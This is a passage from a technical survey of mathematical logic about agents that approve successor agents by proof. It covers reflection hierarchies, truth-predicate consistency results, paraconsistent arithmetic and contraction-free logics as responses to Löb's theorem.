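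The result on the test of use depends on which axioms were used to prove the sentence. If the agent finds φ in its notebook with a note that the proof used only PA, it can infer φ. If the proof also used the new axioms, the agent knows only that PA₁ proves φ, and the schema does not cover that case. The agent could still infer φ if the note listed the new axioms used in the proof. Let R be their conjunction. The agent can then infer that PA proves R → φ, and therefore that R → φ is true. Since it accepts R, it can infer φ.

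By the same reasoning, the agent can approve a successor that has PA and any finite list of the new axioms, but not one that has them all. No finite list is equivalent to the whole set, because if one were, PA₁ would prove its own consistency.

The inheritance test requires a successor that reasons in PA₁. A computer can list the axioms of PA₁ and check its proofs, as it can for PA, so provability in PA₁, written □₁, satisfies necessitation, distribution and positive introspection. By Löb's theorem, PA₁ proves □₁φ → φ only when it proves φ. The agent has therefore given up necessitation only for the predicate that describes PA. The designer cannot remove it for □₁, which describes the agent's own reasoning.

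Defining □ to describe the enlarged system from the start makes an ordinary system inconsistent, because the system then contains its own reflection schema. Alexander (2020) proves in *Self-referential theories* that, given some mild further axioms, a true theory cannot state both its own truth and which program lists its theorems. This is a version of the earlier result about machines, applied to theories.

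### Adding reflection again and again

Since PA₁ is sound, one can add □₁φ → φ for every φ to get PA₂, then repeat the step to get PA₃ and so on, as in the earlier series that starts from ZFC. Alan Turing studied such extensions in a 1939 thesis on systems of logic based on ordinals, and Solomon Feferman developed the theory in 1962. Both continued the series beyond its finite stages. PA_ω combines the axioms of all the finite stages, PA_ω₊₁ adds reflection for PA_ω, and the construction continues through larger ordinals.

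PA_ω, the first infinite stage, proves reflection for every PAₙ, so an agent in PA_ω can approve a successor in PA₁₀₀ or PA₁₀₀₀. The agent can provide for any finite number of further generations, but it has to fix that number when it builds the successor.

An agent reasoning in PA_ω cannot approve a successor that will use whichever PAₙ turns out to be convenient, because it would need a single proof that covers every n. Any proof in PA_ω uses finitely many axioms, so it is already a proof in some PAₙ, and PA can verify this. A proof covering every n would therefore establish reflection for PA_ω, which Löb's theorem rules out. Moving up to PA_ω₊₁ supplies the missing proof, but the agent's equals now reason in PA_ω₊₁ too. Each such move lets the new agent trust the previous one, but not its own equals.

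Turing showed that any true sentence of the form "every number has property P", where a computer can check P for each number, is provable at an early infinite stage of the series. Feferman showed that a stronger form of reflection makes every true sentence of arithmetic provable at some stage.

These theorems do not give an agent a method for discovering truths. The axioms at an infinite stage depend on which program is used to describe the ordinal, and many programs describe the same ordinal. The program used in Turing's proof describes the right ordinal only if the sentence in question is true, so the agent would already have to know that the sentence is true to know that the resulting theory is trustworthy.

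### Which principles can accompany reflection

A truth predicate can replace some of these repeated additions. *Franzen query of March 5* (Field, 1998), a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, proposes a theory that might represent everything we accept in mathematics. It consists of set theory with strong additional axioms, a theory of truth, and the statement that all the axioms of the set theory are true. This theory can reproduce the informal reasoning by which people recognise that the Gödel sentences of the set theory are true.

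If the successor is as strong as the agent, the predicate also has to apply to sentences that mention truth, since the successor will use such sentences itself. In 1987, Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard took twelve principles about such a predicate and determined which combinations are consistent in classical logic when added to a base theory. In the base theory, which contains PA, logical truths and basic arithmetical axioms are true, as is whatever follows from truths by modus ponens.

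Leigh and Rathjen (2012) report in *The Friedman-Sheard programme in intuitionistic logic* that there are exactly nine maximal consistent sets of principles, meaning consistent sets to which none of the remaining principles can be added without contradiction. Only one, labelled H, contains the reflection direction, T(φ) → φ, where T means "is true". The table shows how the other eleven principles relate to the reflection direction.

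| Principle | Together with T(φ) → φ |
|---|---|
| φ → T(φ) | Contradiction |
| Rule: from φ, infer T(φ) (necessitation) | Contradiction |
| Rule: from ¬T(φ), infer ¬φ | Contradiction |
| For every φ, T(φ) or T(¬φ) | Contradiction |
| If "some number has P" is true, then P(n) is true for some n | Contradiction |
| T(φ) → T(T(φ)) (positive introspection) | Consistent |
| If P(n) is true for every n, then "every number has P" is true | Consistent |
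| T(T(φ)) → T(φ) | Follows |
| Never both T(φ) and T(¬φ) | Follows |
| Rule: from T(φ), infer φ | Follows |
| Rule: from ¬φ, infer ¬T(φ) | Follows |

All five contradictions come from one sentence, λ, which is now equivalent to ¬T(λ). As in Montague's argument, reflection is enough to prove both ¬T(λ) and λ. Either necessitation or the converse schema φ → T(φ) would then give T(λ) from λ, and the rule from ¬T(φ) to ¬φ would give ¬λ from ¬T(λ).

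If, for every sentence, either it or its negation were true, then ¬λ would be true, since λ is not, and reflection would again give ¬λ. The principle about "some number" leads to the same result because it implies that, for every sentence φ, either φ or ¬φ is true. This follows from applying the principle to the logical truth that some number is either 0 while φ holds, or 1 while φ fails.

Set H thus permits positive introspection but not necessitation. Five of the nine sets contain necessitation, and an agent that chooses one of them must give up the reflection direction. One of the five is the Friedman–Sheard theory discussed earlier, which, according to *Development Processes* (2025), proves φ exactly when it proves that φ is true. Reflection and necessitation remain incompatible in intuitionistic logic, which lacks excluded middle. Leigh and Rathjen repeated the classification for that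 logic and again found nine maximal sets, none of which contains both principles.

An agent that reasons in H cannot use the natural argument to approve a successor that also reasons in H. The argument is that all the successor's axioms are true and its rules preserve truth, so whatever it proves is true, and by reflection the agent can accept it. The step about the axioms fails because one of them is T(λ) → λ.

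1. Suppose that T(λ) → λ is true.
2. The sentence ¬T(λ) → λ is also true, since it follows from the definition of λ by logic and basic arithmetic.
3. These two sentences together imply λ, so λ is true.
4. But the theory proves ¬T(λ), so the supposition in line 1 is false.

The agent therefore proves that one of its own axioms is not true. In PA₁, the agent could not approve a successor equal to itself because □ described only PA. In H, the predicate applies to the successor's axioms, but the agent can prove that they are not all true.

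## Giving up modus ponens: arithmetic that tolerates contradictions

In the systems considered so far, a single contradiction makes a theory useless, because it implies every sentence. Logicians call this principle explosion, and they call a logic without it paraconsistent. A theory based on such a logic can be inconsistent, meaning that it proves some sentence and its negation, without being trivial, meaning that it proves every sentence. An agent could accept the reflection schema along with necessitation and self-reference, and tolerate the contradictions that follow. In the best-known paraconsistent logic, the agent has to give up modus ponens.

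One can use a paraconsistent logic without believing that any contradiction is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) gives the example of a computer that draws inferences from a large store of information. Some entries will conflict, but those conflicts should not make the computer answer every query with nonsense. Graham Priest goes further and defends dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true.

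### The Logic of Paradox

Priest's Logic of Paradox (LP) has three truth values: *true*, *false* and *both*. A sentence holds if its value is *true* or *both*. Negation exchanges *true* and *false*, and leaves the value *both* unchanged. If we rank the values with *true* highest and *false* lowest, "A or B" takes the higher of the values of A and B, and "A and B" takes the lower. The conditional A → B abbreviates ¬A ∨ B, as in classical logic.

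Tedder (2014), in *Paraconsistent Logic for Dialethic Arithmetics*, sets out Priest's proof that LP has exactly the same logical truths as classical logic, including (A ∧ ¬A) → B. The two logics differ over which inferences are valid. In LP, B does not follow from A ∧ ¬A, because if A is both true and false and B is only false, the premise holds but B does not.

Modus ponens fails in the same case. The table shows the value of □A → A (short for ¬□A ∨ A) whenever □A holds.

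| □A | A | □A → A |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | both | both |
| true | false | false |
| both | true | true |
| both | both | both |
| both | false | both |

In the last row, □A is both true and false, so ¬□A is too, which is enough to make □A → A hold. The agent therefore has □A and □A → A, but A is false and not also true. Modus ponens fails only in this row, so it matters whether an arithmetic based on LP contains a sentence A of this kind.

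### Merging numbers

Robert Meyer began the main line of research on inconsistent arithmetic in 1976. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inconsistent Mathematics* describes, he treated whole numbers as identical if they differ by a multiple of two, so that 0 = 2 and its negation both hold. Priest's *In Contradiction* uses a more general form of this construction, called a collapsed model.

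One of Priest's examples leaves the numbers from 0 to 9 alone and merges any two numbers from 10 onwards that differ by a multiple of 6. Sixteen numbers remain, and the successor of 15 is 10. The equation 10 = 16 holds because 10 and 16 are now the same object. But 10 ≠ 16 also holds, because the merger preserves the fact that they were different. Since 16 is now another name for 10, 10 ≠ 10 holds as well. Small numbers behave normally, so 2 + 2 = 4 is only true and 0 = 1 is only false, but 5 + 5 = 10 is both true and false.

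Merging numbers can make a true or false sentence both true and false, but it never removes a truth value the sentence already had. Priest calls this the Collapsing Lemma. So every truth about the ordinary numbers still holds in the collapsed model, even the statement that there is no greatest number.

Let Θ be the set of all sentences that hold in the model with sixteen numbers. It contains every truth of standard arithmetic, but it isn't trivial, because it lacks 0 = 1. It is also complete, since it contains every sentence, its negation, or both. A computer can decide whether a sentence belongs to Θ by evaluating it, checking all sixteen numbers for each quantifier. No consistent theory that includes PA has such a decision procedure. Because membership is decidable, Θ has a computable list of axioms, so it makes sense to speak of provability in Θ.

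### Why the schema holds

Arithmetic can define any set that a computer can decide, so it has a formula □A expressing that A belongs to Θ. If A belongs to Θ, then □A is true of the ordinary numbers, so Θ contains □A. If A does not belong to Θ, then ¬□A is true of the ordinary numbers, so Θ contains ¬□A. Priest derives the reflection schema from these two facts. Θ contains either A or ¬□A, and either one entails ¬□A ∨ A.

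The agent therefore passes the acceptance test for the system it reasons in, unlike the agent in PA₁. Θ also contains ¬□(0 = 1), which expresses Θ's non-triviality. Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to its own unprovability, is both provable and refutable in Θ.

Priest warns that Θ may contain both □A and ¬□A. In the example with sixteen numbers, this happens for every sentence if we use Gödel's original coding, which codes a sentence as a product of powers of 2, 3, 5 and so on, with one prime for each symbol in the sentence. The code of any sentence with three or more symbols is therefore a multiple of 6 and greater than 10. The model merges all such numbers, so every sentence has the same code, and □A has the same value for every sentence A. Since □(0 = 0) and ¬□(0 = 1) hold, □A is both true and false for every A.

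The last row of the table therefore describes a case that does occur, in which □(0 = 1) is both true and false, 0 = 1 is only false, and the instance □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 holds. A larger model can postpone the difficulty by letting short sentences have their own codes. But any finite model has only finitely many numbers to use as codes, so infinitely many sentences must share them.

Priest also describes an infinite model that keeps all the ordinary numbers separate and adds one inconsistent "point at infinity". An agent that searches for proofs needs a theory with a computable list of axioms, but when Priest wrote, it was an open question whether any infinite model of this kind has such a theory.

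When A is 0 = 1, Θ contains the first eleven lines of the twelve-line proof of Löb's theorem but not the last, 0 = 1, which the proof obtains from lines 9 and 11 by modus ponens. Lines 1 and 2 are in Θ because they follow from the definition of S and are true of the ordinary numbers, and Θ contains every such truth. Lines 3 to 9 and line 11 are in Θ because each is either a sentence □B or a conditional that begins with one, and □B is always both true and false. Line 10 is S. If S were not in Θ, □S would be false of the ordinary numbers, so □S → 0 = 1 would be true of them, and so would S. But then Θ would contain S after all.

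### What the agent can do with the schema

The agent's argument for approving a successor fails for the same reason, because the agent needs modus ponens to get from □(a → G) to a → G. The agent also cannot postpone modus ponens by reasoning under an assumption. Let P be the sentence "the agent builds the successor", and suppose the agent has proved P → □A and □A → A. In classical logic these imply P → A. In LP they do not, because P may be true while □A is both true and false and A is false, so the agent cannot conclude that building the successor would lead to A.

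An agent could instead treat □(a → G) as sufficient permission to take action a, without deriving a → G. But in the example, □(a → G) is a theorem for every action a, so the agent would have permission to do anything. It could also prove that it lacks permission, but this would not prevent it from acting.

Priest's minimally inconsistent LP recovers classical reasoning where there are no contradictions. It is a variant of LP that considers only the models with as little contradiction as the premises allow. Given just □A and □A → A, one may infer A, since nothing forces □A to be contradictory. If one later learns ¬□A, one has to withdraw the conclusion.

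This suits a person revising a theory better than an agent that acts as soon as it has a proof. The agent may take the action before it finds the theorem that cancels its licence. It would have to search the whole theory or use a decision procedure to check first that no such theorem exists. With a decision procedure for Θ, it could evaluate a → G directly and would not need the schema.

### Paraconsistent tiling agents

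*Paraconsistent Tiling Agents* proposes using LP for agents that build successors. The draft was posted to a research forum on agent foundations in April 2015 under the account name IAFF-User-4. Its system, PA⋆, applies LP to Peano arithmetic and proves the reflection schema for itself. A commenter pointed out that the draft's result on "quantified belief" needs a version of the schema with a variable, ∀x(□φ(x) → φ(x)), where □φ(x) concerns the numeral for x. An agent needs this version to cover all of a successor's possible actions in a single statement.

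The draft discusses an agent that proves both that action a achieves its goal G (a → G) and that a does not (a → ¬G). One of the draft's proposed solutions begins with the agent "realizing the contradiction". The commenter objected that nothing in the design lets the agent do this. The agent takes action a if it proves a → G, and it does not check whether it has also proved a → ¬G.

The commenter suggested a stricter condition for acting:

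(a → G) ∧ ¬(a → ¬G)

The agent is meant to take action a only if a consistently achieves G. The commenter suspected that "consistently" would be hard to express in a paraconsistent logic. The author replied that the condition just requires a → G to be only true, which is one of LP's values. The author also thought that every paraconsistent agent should have this condition, since an agent without it would do things it could prove would fail.

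The truth tables support the commenter. Suppose that a is true and G has the value both, meaning true and false. Then a → G and a → ¬G each have the value both. So does the negation of a → ¬G, and the stricter condition holds. The agent may therefore act even though it can also prove that the action will not achieve the goal. No other formula of LP would help, because a formula has the value both whenever all its basic sentences do, so no formula can be false exactly when a → G is contradictory.

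The condition has a second problem. Since a → ¬G is short for ¬a ∨ ¬G, its negation is equivalent to a ∧ G, so the agent would have to prove that it was going to take the action before it had permission to take it.

A designer could put the check in the agent's program instead of in a formula. Suppose the agent reasons in Θ, and before acting, its program uses the decision procedure to confirm that a → G is a theorem and a → ¬G is not. This agent is reliable in one respect, since it will not act if a → G is false of the ordinary numbers. In that case a would be true and G false, so a → ¬G would be true, Θ would contain it, and the check would fail.

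However, the agent cannot use this fact to approve a successor with the same program. It would have to reason about the result of the successor's check, and therefore about □(a → G) and □(a → ¬G). In the example, the agent's theory proves both sentences and their negations for every action, so it contradicts itself about the check's result, even though the check works when the agent runs it.

The commenter mainly asked whether a proof that action a leads to G ever guarantees that G happens. The procrastination paradox shows that accepting the schema does not guarantee this in general. The commenter wanted a class of sentences that are true of the ordinary numbers whenever PA⋆ proves them, and a reason to think that the agent would do better than one using a plainly inconsistent system. The author replied that almost everything of interest in PA⋆ is consistent, but did not identify such a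 class.

A partial answer for Θ is that a sentence is true of the ordinary numbers if Θ contains it but not its negation, because Θ contains whichever of the two is true. This criterion covers 2 + 2 = 4, but it excludes even the sentence that every number equals itself, because Θ also contains 10 ≠ 10 and therefore that sentence's negation.

Statements that something exists are especially unreliable. No ordinary number x satisfies x + 6 = x, yet Θ contains the statement that some number does, because 10 + 6 = 10 holds in the model. An agent that wants something to happen at some future time would face the same risk. It might prove that the event will happen even though the only time at which it does is one that the merger created.

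### Adding a better conditional

The discussion also asked whether LP could be given a stronger conditional that obeys modus ponens. The author thought the conditional of RM3, a related three-valued logic, would probably work. In RM3, A → B is false whenever A has a higher value than B. It has the value "both" (true and false) when A and B both have that value, and it is true in all other cases. If A and A → B hold, B cannot have the value "false", so modus ponens is valid.

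This fails for a reason the author gives in the same reply. A conditional that obeys contraction leads to triviality through Curry's paradox if it is used in the full truth schema, T(A) ↔ A. The RM3 conditional obeys contraction, because if A → B fails, then it is false and A holds, so A → (A → B) is also false. Let C be the Curry sentence T(C) → 0 = 1. If T(C) is true or both, C is false, and if T(C) is false, C is true. So one direction of T(C) ↔ C is false whichever of the three values T(C) takes.

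The agent does not need the full schema for truth, but the reflection schema and necessitation are already enough to prove 0 = 1. Let C now be the sentence □C → 0 = 1. The reflection schema gives □C → C, which is □C → (□C → 0 = 1). Contraction reduces this to □C → 0 = 1, which is C itself. Necessitation then gives □C, and modus ponens gives 0 = 1.

Tedder adds a conditional to LP for a different purpose, which is to give axioms for the collapsed models. LP is unsuitable for ordinary axiomatic proofs because most of the usual inferences with "if" fail, so Tedder uses a logic called A3. Theorems can then be derived step by step, but the schema is still unusable. In our example, □(0 = 1) holds and 0 = 1 does not, so "if □(0 = 1), then 0 = 1" cannot hold for any conditional that obeys modus ponens. The agent cannot use the schema with the old conditional, and the schema is false with the new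 one.

### Can mathematics do without modus ponens?

Priest's reasons for wanting an arithmetic that proves the schema □A → A are philosophical. A proof, in the everyday sense, is an argument that establishes its conclusion as true. On this view, □A → A is true by the meaning of "proof", and necessitation is equally secure because a proof of A also shows that A is provable. Together these principles give Montague's contradiction, which Priest accepts as a result about arithmetic instead of looking for a mistake.

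Priest argues that the contradiction already arises in the language of pure arithmetic. He reasons that our informal methods of proof must amount to a list of axioms and rules, because people have to be able to learn them and recognise a proof when they see one, and because the human brain is presumably a finite machine. If the methods do amount to such a list, arithmetic can define provability by them, and the corresponding Gödel sentence is an ordinary sentence about numbers.

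In Inference, Priest identifies modus ponens and contraction as the only two steps that could be at fault in Löb's proof. Contraction looks more dubious, but Priest suspects that many standard results about numbers would be lost without it. Giving up modus ponens seems worse but loses fewer of them, because theories such as Θ contain every truth of standard arithmetic. Priest concludes that mathematics does not depend on modus ponens.

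Zach Weber, a philosopher at the University of Otago, replied in a letter to Inference that this argument relies on the rule it is meant to replace. The Collapsing Lemma, which establishes that the collapsed models preserve every truth, is proved by induction. The claim holds for the simplest sentences, and it holds for longer sentences if it holds for their parts, so by modus ponens it holds for all sentences. If Priest gives up modus ponens, Weber argues, this proof is invalid by Priest's own standards.

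A designer who accepts classical logic can ignore this objection, because the designer can use classical logic to study a theory that lacks it. The objection does matter for an agent that reasons only in LP, because the agent could not repeat the designer's argument that its theory contains every arithmetical truth. It therefore could not use that argument to justify building another agent with the same theory.

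Weber also objects to Priest's use of "provable". The claim that Θ proves every arithmetical truth means that we can see from outside the theory that each truth holds in the model, not that someone working inside the theory could deduce it as in ordinary mathematics. Weber agrees with Priest that the proofs of Löb's theorem and Curry's paradox should fail together, but thinks losing modus ponens is no better than the problem it solves. Weber's own book on inconsistent mathematics keeps the rule.

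Jonas Becker Arenhart, in a second letter to Inference (2022), regards classical and inconsistent arithmetic as different approaches, each to be judged by its own standards and its usefulness. But he also notes a drawback of Priest's approach: if some theorems are contradictory, a proof may establish something false. This drawback is serious for an agent that treats a proof as permission to act. Because some falsehoods have proofs in Θ, the agent may take a bad action, whereas in classical arithmetic it may miss a good one because some truths have no proof.

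### When "is a proof of" becomes contradictory

To examine how far these contradictions reach, Shapiro (2002), in *Incompleteness and Inconsistency*, constructs PA*, a theory that combines Peano arithmetic with Priest's logic and has its own truth predicate. PA* proves its own soundness and its own Gödel sentence, G, which is equivalent to ¬□G.

Let g be the code of a proof of G. PA* can verify by calculation that g codes a proof of G. But it also proves ¬□G, which means that no number codes such a proof, so g does not. Shapiro concludes that anyone who regards PA* as sound must accept that g both does and does not code a proof of G. The contradiction concerns a mechanical check, not truth or infinity. Shapiro asks how one could verify that g does not code a proof of G when a careful check has already confirmed that it does.

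Priest accepts the contradiction. In an inconsistent arithmetic, a number can differ from itself, as 10 does in the model above. Suppose g is 37. Denying that g codes the proof then means asserting that g ≠ 37, which holds if 37 ≠ 37 does. In LP, one establishes a sentence and its negation by separate procedures, so confirming that 37 = 37 does not settle whether 37 ≠ 37. Priest also suggests that the contradictory numbers may be too large to matter to people in practice.

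Shapiro also argues that a thorough dialetheist would have to regard ordinary PA as inconsistent too, because PA can represent every mechanical check of this kind. Priest replies that PA would then represent only the consistent part of the facts. In the example with sixteen numbers, 10 is the successor of both 9 and 15. PA proves that 10 is the successor of 9 but not of 15, so it remains consistent by leaving out some of what holds in the model.

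Priest distinguishes abstract proofs from the marks on paper that represent them, and holds that the marks may behave consistently even if the proofs do not. An agent's proof checker is also physical, and on any given run it either accepts a proof or rejects it. The checker can therefore behave consistently even if the theory of proofs is inconsistent, but this gap between the two makes it harder for the agent to trust a successor. To approve a successor, the agent has to predict which proofs the successor's checker will accept. If the agent's theory implies both that g is a proof and that g is not a proof, the agent cannot tell from these theorems alone what the checker will do.

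## Giving up contraction: using each assumption only once

Priest suspects two steps in the proof of Löb's theorem, contraction and modus ponens, and he prefers to drop modus ponens. In a logic without contraction, the proof stops at line 7, □S → (□S → □A), because no rule merges the two uses of □S. An agent reasoning in such a logic can keep modus ponens, necessitation, positive introspection and self-reference.

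### Curry's paradox

Philosophers first became interested in dropping contraction because of Curry's paradox, which has almost the same structure as Löb's proof. The paradox starts from a sentence C, such as "If this sentence is true, then all numbers are prime". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017) gives an argument from C that seems to prove that all numbers are prime.

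1. Suppose that C is true.
2. Then if C is true, all numbers are prime (the content of C).
3. All numbers are prime (modus ponens, from lines 1 and 2).
4. Hence, without the supposition, if C is true, all numbers are prime.
5. C is true, because line 4 is C.
6. All numbers are prime (modus ponens, from lines 4 and 5).

Line 3 uses the supposition twice, once to obtain the conditional on line 2 and once to satisfy its condition. The table compares this with Löb's proof. T stands for "is true" and A for the sentence to be proved.

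| | Löb's proof | Curry's paradox |
|---|---|---|
| Self-referential sentence | S ↔ (□S → A) | C ↔ (T(C) → A) |
| Before contraction | □S → (□S → □A) | T(C) → (T(C) → A) |
| After contraction | □S → □A | T(C) → A |

In 1942, Haskell Curry published the first version of the paradox, which was about properties instead of truth. The version about truth appeared in 1955, in a paper by Peter Geach and in the paper where Löb proved his theorem. Löb credited it to a referee, the logician Leon Henkin, who had noticed that Löb's method also produces a paradox in ordinary language. The argument contains no negation, so changing the rules for "not" does not block it.

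### Assumptions as resources

In a logic without contraction, each assumption can be used only once, so a conclusion may follow from A taken twice without following from A taken once. Assumptions work like coins in a vending machine that sells coffee for two coins. If I insert one coin and then another, I get coffee, but it doesn't follow that I get coffee if I insert only one.

An agent can use a theorem as often as it likes, because a theorem depends on no assumptions and can be proved again each time. The agent has to count uses only when it reasons from an assumption.

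Without contraction, "and" has two meanings. The multiplicative conjunction A ⊗ B supplies both A and B. The additive conjunction A & B supplies either one, as one chooses, but not both. If tea and coffee cost one coin each, a single coin buys "tea & coffee" but not "tea ⊗ coffee". Similarly, A implies A & A but not A ⊗ A. Logicians call a logic without contraction affine if its proofs may leave some assumptions unused.

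In *Two flavors of Curry's paradox*, Beall and Murzi (2011) consider an obvious objection to giving up contraction, which is that if A is true in a situation, it remains true however many times we appeal to it. They are sympathetic, but reply that the objection assumes valid arguments are those that preserve truth, and that one can instead think of premises as resources. An agent cannot easily adopt this reply, because the agent relies on its successor's proofs to lead from truths to truths.

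### How much contraction Gödel's theorem needs

In *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics*, Beklemishev and Shamkanov (2018) prove the theorem with very few assumptions about logic. They write x ≤ y when y is derivable from x, and assume this relation is reflexive and transitive. The symbol ⊤ stands for a provable sentence and ⊥ for a contradiction. Because the logic may lack negation, they add an operator ⊠ for "is refutable" alongside □, and the two operators satisfy four conditions.

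- If x ≤ y, then □x ≤ □y and ⊠y ≤ ⊠x.
- ⊤ ≤ ⊠⊥, so the system proves that ⊥ is refutable.
- If x ≤ □y and x ≤ ⊠y, then x ≤ ⊠⊤. A sentence that is both provable and refutable makes the system inconsistent, which ⊠⊤ expresses.
- ⊠x ≤ □⊠x, a counterpart of positive introspection.

The proof also needs a sentence p equivalent to ⊠p, its own refutability. Robert Jeroslow had used such a sentence in place of Gödel's.

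1. ⊠p ≤ □⊠p (fourth condition)
2. ⊠p ≤ □p (line 1, since ⊠p is equivalent to p)
3. ⊠p ≤ ⊠⊤ (third condition, from line 2 and ⊠p ≤ ⊠p)
4. p ≤ ⊠⊤ (line 3, since p is equivalent to ⊠p)
5. Suppose the system refutes its own inconsistency, so that ⊠⊤ ≤ ⊥. Then p ≤ ⊥.
6. ⊠⊥ ≤ ⊠p (first condition, from line 5), and hence ⊠⊥ ≤ ⊥.
7. ⊤ ≤ ⊥ (second condition and line 6), so the system is inconsistent.

The third condition requires contraction because it uses x twice, to derive both □y and ⊠y. The proof applies this condition only once, on line 3, where x is ⊠p. In a logic with negation, ⊠p is the sentence □¬p. Beklemishev and Shamkanov conclude that Gödel's theorem needs contraction only for sentences of the form □φ. The same is true of Löb's proof. Restricting contraction only for other sentences therefore blocks neither proof.

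### A system in which Löb's theorem fails

Beklemishev and Shamkanov also construct a system without contraction, here called F. It is an affine propositional logic in which □ obeys necessitation, distribution and positive introspection. F contains no arithmetic, so it has an operator that supplies the fixed-point sentences. For any formula A(x) in which x occurs only inside □, the operator produces a sentence B equivalent to A(B).

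F differs from ordinary modal logic mainly in its rule for □. To derive □A from □B in an ordinary logic with positive introspection, it is enough to derive A from B and □B together. In F, we must derive A from B alone or from □B alone. Löb's proof needs both assumptions, because A follows from S and □S together but not from either alone.

To show what F cannot prove, Beklemishev and Shamkanov first show that any proof using a lemma can be replaced by a direct proof that is shorter than the proof of the lemma and the rest combined. In ordinary logic, removing a lemma can make a proof much longer, because the proof may use the lemma many times. A direct proof is built from parts of its conclusion, so one can search for it by working backwards through the possible last steps.

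- F does not prove □(□⊥ → ⊥) → □⊥, the formalised version of Gödel's second theorem.
- Löb's rule, which allows one to infer A from □A → A, fails. Let H be a sentence equivalent to □H, its own provability. F proves □H → H but not H, whereas PA proves H by Löb's theorem.
- F has infinitely many sentences like H, no two of them equivalent, and infinitely many Gödel sentences. Those in the proof differ only in the name of a variable, which F has no rule for changing.

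A variant of F that allows infinitely deep proofs obeys Löb's rule but still does not prove the formalised theorem.

F still fails the test of acceptance. It does not prove even its own consistency, ¬□⊥, which is an instance of the reflection schema. Beklemishev and Shamkanov believed that adding an operator for reusing selected assumptions would give a consistent system that proves its own consistency, but left this for later work.

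A purely propositional system needs only a simpler addition to F, the whole schema □A → A. To show that the result is consistent, we give each sentence a value from 0 to 1, as in Jan Łukasiewicz's infinite-valued logic. The contradiction ⊥ has the value 0, and □A has the same value as A. A conditional A → B has the value 1 if B's value is at least as high as A's, and otherwise its value is 1 minus the difference. Every axiom then has the value 1. If a rule's premises have the value 1, so does its conclusion, so ⊥ is not a theorem.

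Fixed-point sentences also have values. The Gödel sentence, equivalent to □G → ⊥, has the value ½, because that is the only number equal to 1 minus itself. The value of a formula varies continuously with the values of its parts, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that any finite set of these sentences can be given values. A finite set is enough because a proof contains only finitely many sentences. The three values 0, ½ and 1 are not enough, because a sentence X equivalent to □X → (□X → ⊥) must have the value ⅔. Moh Shaw-Kwei used a double conditional of this kind in 1954 to show that Curry's paradox returns in three-valued logic.

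The extended system passes both the test of acceptance and the test of use for results in a notebook, the latter because φ follows from □φ and □φ → φ by modus ponens. But the model shows only that the system is consistent. It gives □A and A the same value, which would make every truth provable, so it cannot describe actual proofs.

### Why contraction returns in mathematics

The model fails once sentences can refer to all the whole numbers. Let Kⁿ be n copies of K joined by ⊗, and let K be equivalent to "for some n, Kⁿ is not provable". If K has the value 1, so does every Kⁿ, which makes K's value 0. If K has a lower value, each further copy lowers the value of Kⁿ by the same amount until it reaches 0, which makes K's value 1. So K cannot have a value if n ranges over the ordinary whole numbers. Another interpretation of □ might avoid this problem, but it would have to account for how provability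 behaves in arithmetic.

Shamkanov studied a version of Peano arithmetic based on affine logic, which lacks general contraction. It still allows contraction for sentences of the form □φ, so Gödel's second theorem holds in it. Contraction probably works for these sentences because □φ means that some number codes a proof of φ, and one can check the same number repeatedly. Löb's proof also works, so this arithmetic cannot consistently contain the reflection schema for itself.

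Contraction returns in set theory for a different reason. Vyacheslav Grishin showed that without contraction one can consistently assume that every condition defines a set, an assumption that ordinarily leads to Russell's paradox. But he also showed that contraction becomes provable if one adds extensionality, the principle that sets with the same members are identical. The proof relies on the fact that one can reuse an identity. Given u = v, we can replace the second u in each half of the trivial theorem (u = u) ⊗ (u = u) with v and obtain (u = v) ⊗ (u = v). For any sentence A, extensionality makes the set of all x such that A holds identical to the set of everything exactly when A is true. Every sentence is therefore equivalent to an identity, so one can reuse it.

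Beklemishev and Shamkanov knew of no convincing mathematical theory in a weak logic for which Gödel's second theorem fails. Priest wrote in Inference in 2021 that logicians had done little work on arithmetic without contraction.

### Stating that modus ponens preserves truth

Even with a suitable arithmetic, the agent would have trouble explaining why it trusts its successor. Part of the explanation is that the successor's rules preserve truth. For modus ponens, this means that if A and A → B are true, then B is true. To express this without the word "true", the agent needs the single implication (A ∧ (A → B)) → B. Robert Meyer, Richard Routley and Michael Dunn showed in 1979 that this implication produces Curry's paradox. Let C be a sentence equivalent to C → ⊥.

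1. (C ∧ (C → ⊥)) → ⊥ (the implication, with ⊥ for B)
2. (C ∧ C) → ⊥ (line 1, since C → ⊥ is equivalent to C)
3. C → ⊥ (line 2, since C implies C ∧ C)
4. C (line 3, since C is equivalent to C → ⊥)
5. ⊥ (modus ponens, from lines 3 and 4)

This argument fails in an affine logic whichever "and" we choose. With &, line 3 would follow from line 2, but line 1 is not a theorem. With ⊗, line 1 is a theorem, but C does not imply C ⊗ C. In the model above, C has the value ½. C & (C → ⊥) also has the value ½, so line 1 is not fully true with &. C ⊗ (C → ⊥) has the value 0.

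The agent can therefore use ⊗ to state that a single application of modus ponens preserves truth. To cover whole proofs, it would argue by induction that if every earlier line of a proof is true, the next one is too. But the usual "every" behaves like &, so the agent can use it to get any one earlier line, but not the two that modus ponens needs. Elia Zardini has proposed a version of "every" that behaves like ⊗, but one of its rules requires infinitely many premises, so no program could check proofs that use that rule.

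Some philosophers weaken only the conditional and still let proofs reuse assumptions. As Beall and Murzi explain, they then cannot assert that valid arguments preserve truth. Beall and Hartry Field, who had both defended such theories, accepted this consequence. An agent that also accepted it would have to give up its reason for trusting its successor's proofs.

### The dispute over naive validity

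Beall and Murzi argue that weakening the conditional does not solve the whole problem, because a similar paradox arises without a conditional. Let Val(A, B) mean that the argument from A to B is valid. Two principles about Val seem obvious.

- Validity proof: if B follows from A, then Val(A, B) is a theorem.
- Validity detachment: B follows from A and Val(A, B) together.

If A is a trivial truth, the first principle becomes necessitation and the second becomes the inference from □B to B. An agent that wants both the reflection schema and necessitation therefore wants something close to this "naive" notion of validity.

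Let π be equivalent to Val(π, ⊥), and suppose π. Then Val(π, ⊥) holds, so detachment gives ⊥. This derivation uses π twice. Val(π, ⊥) is then a theorem by validity proof, so π is too, and detachment gives ⊥ without any supposition. Beall and Murzi regard dropping contraction as the most natural response for those who already revise logic to deal with Curry's paradox, but they do not commit to it. Lionel Shapiro (not the Shapiro who constructed PA*) had already reached a similar view.

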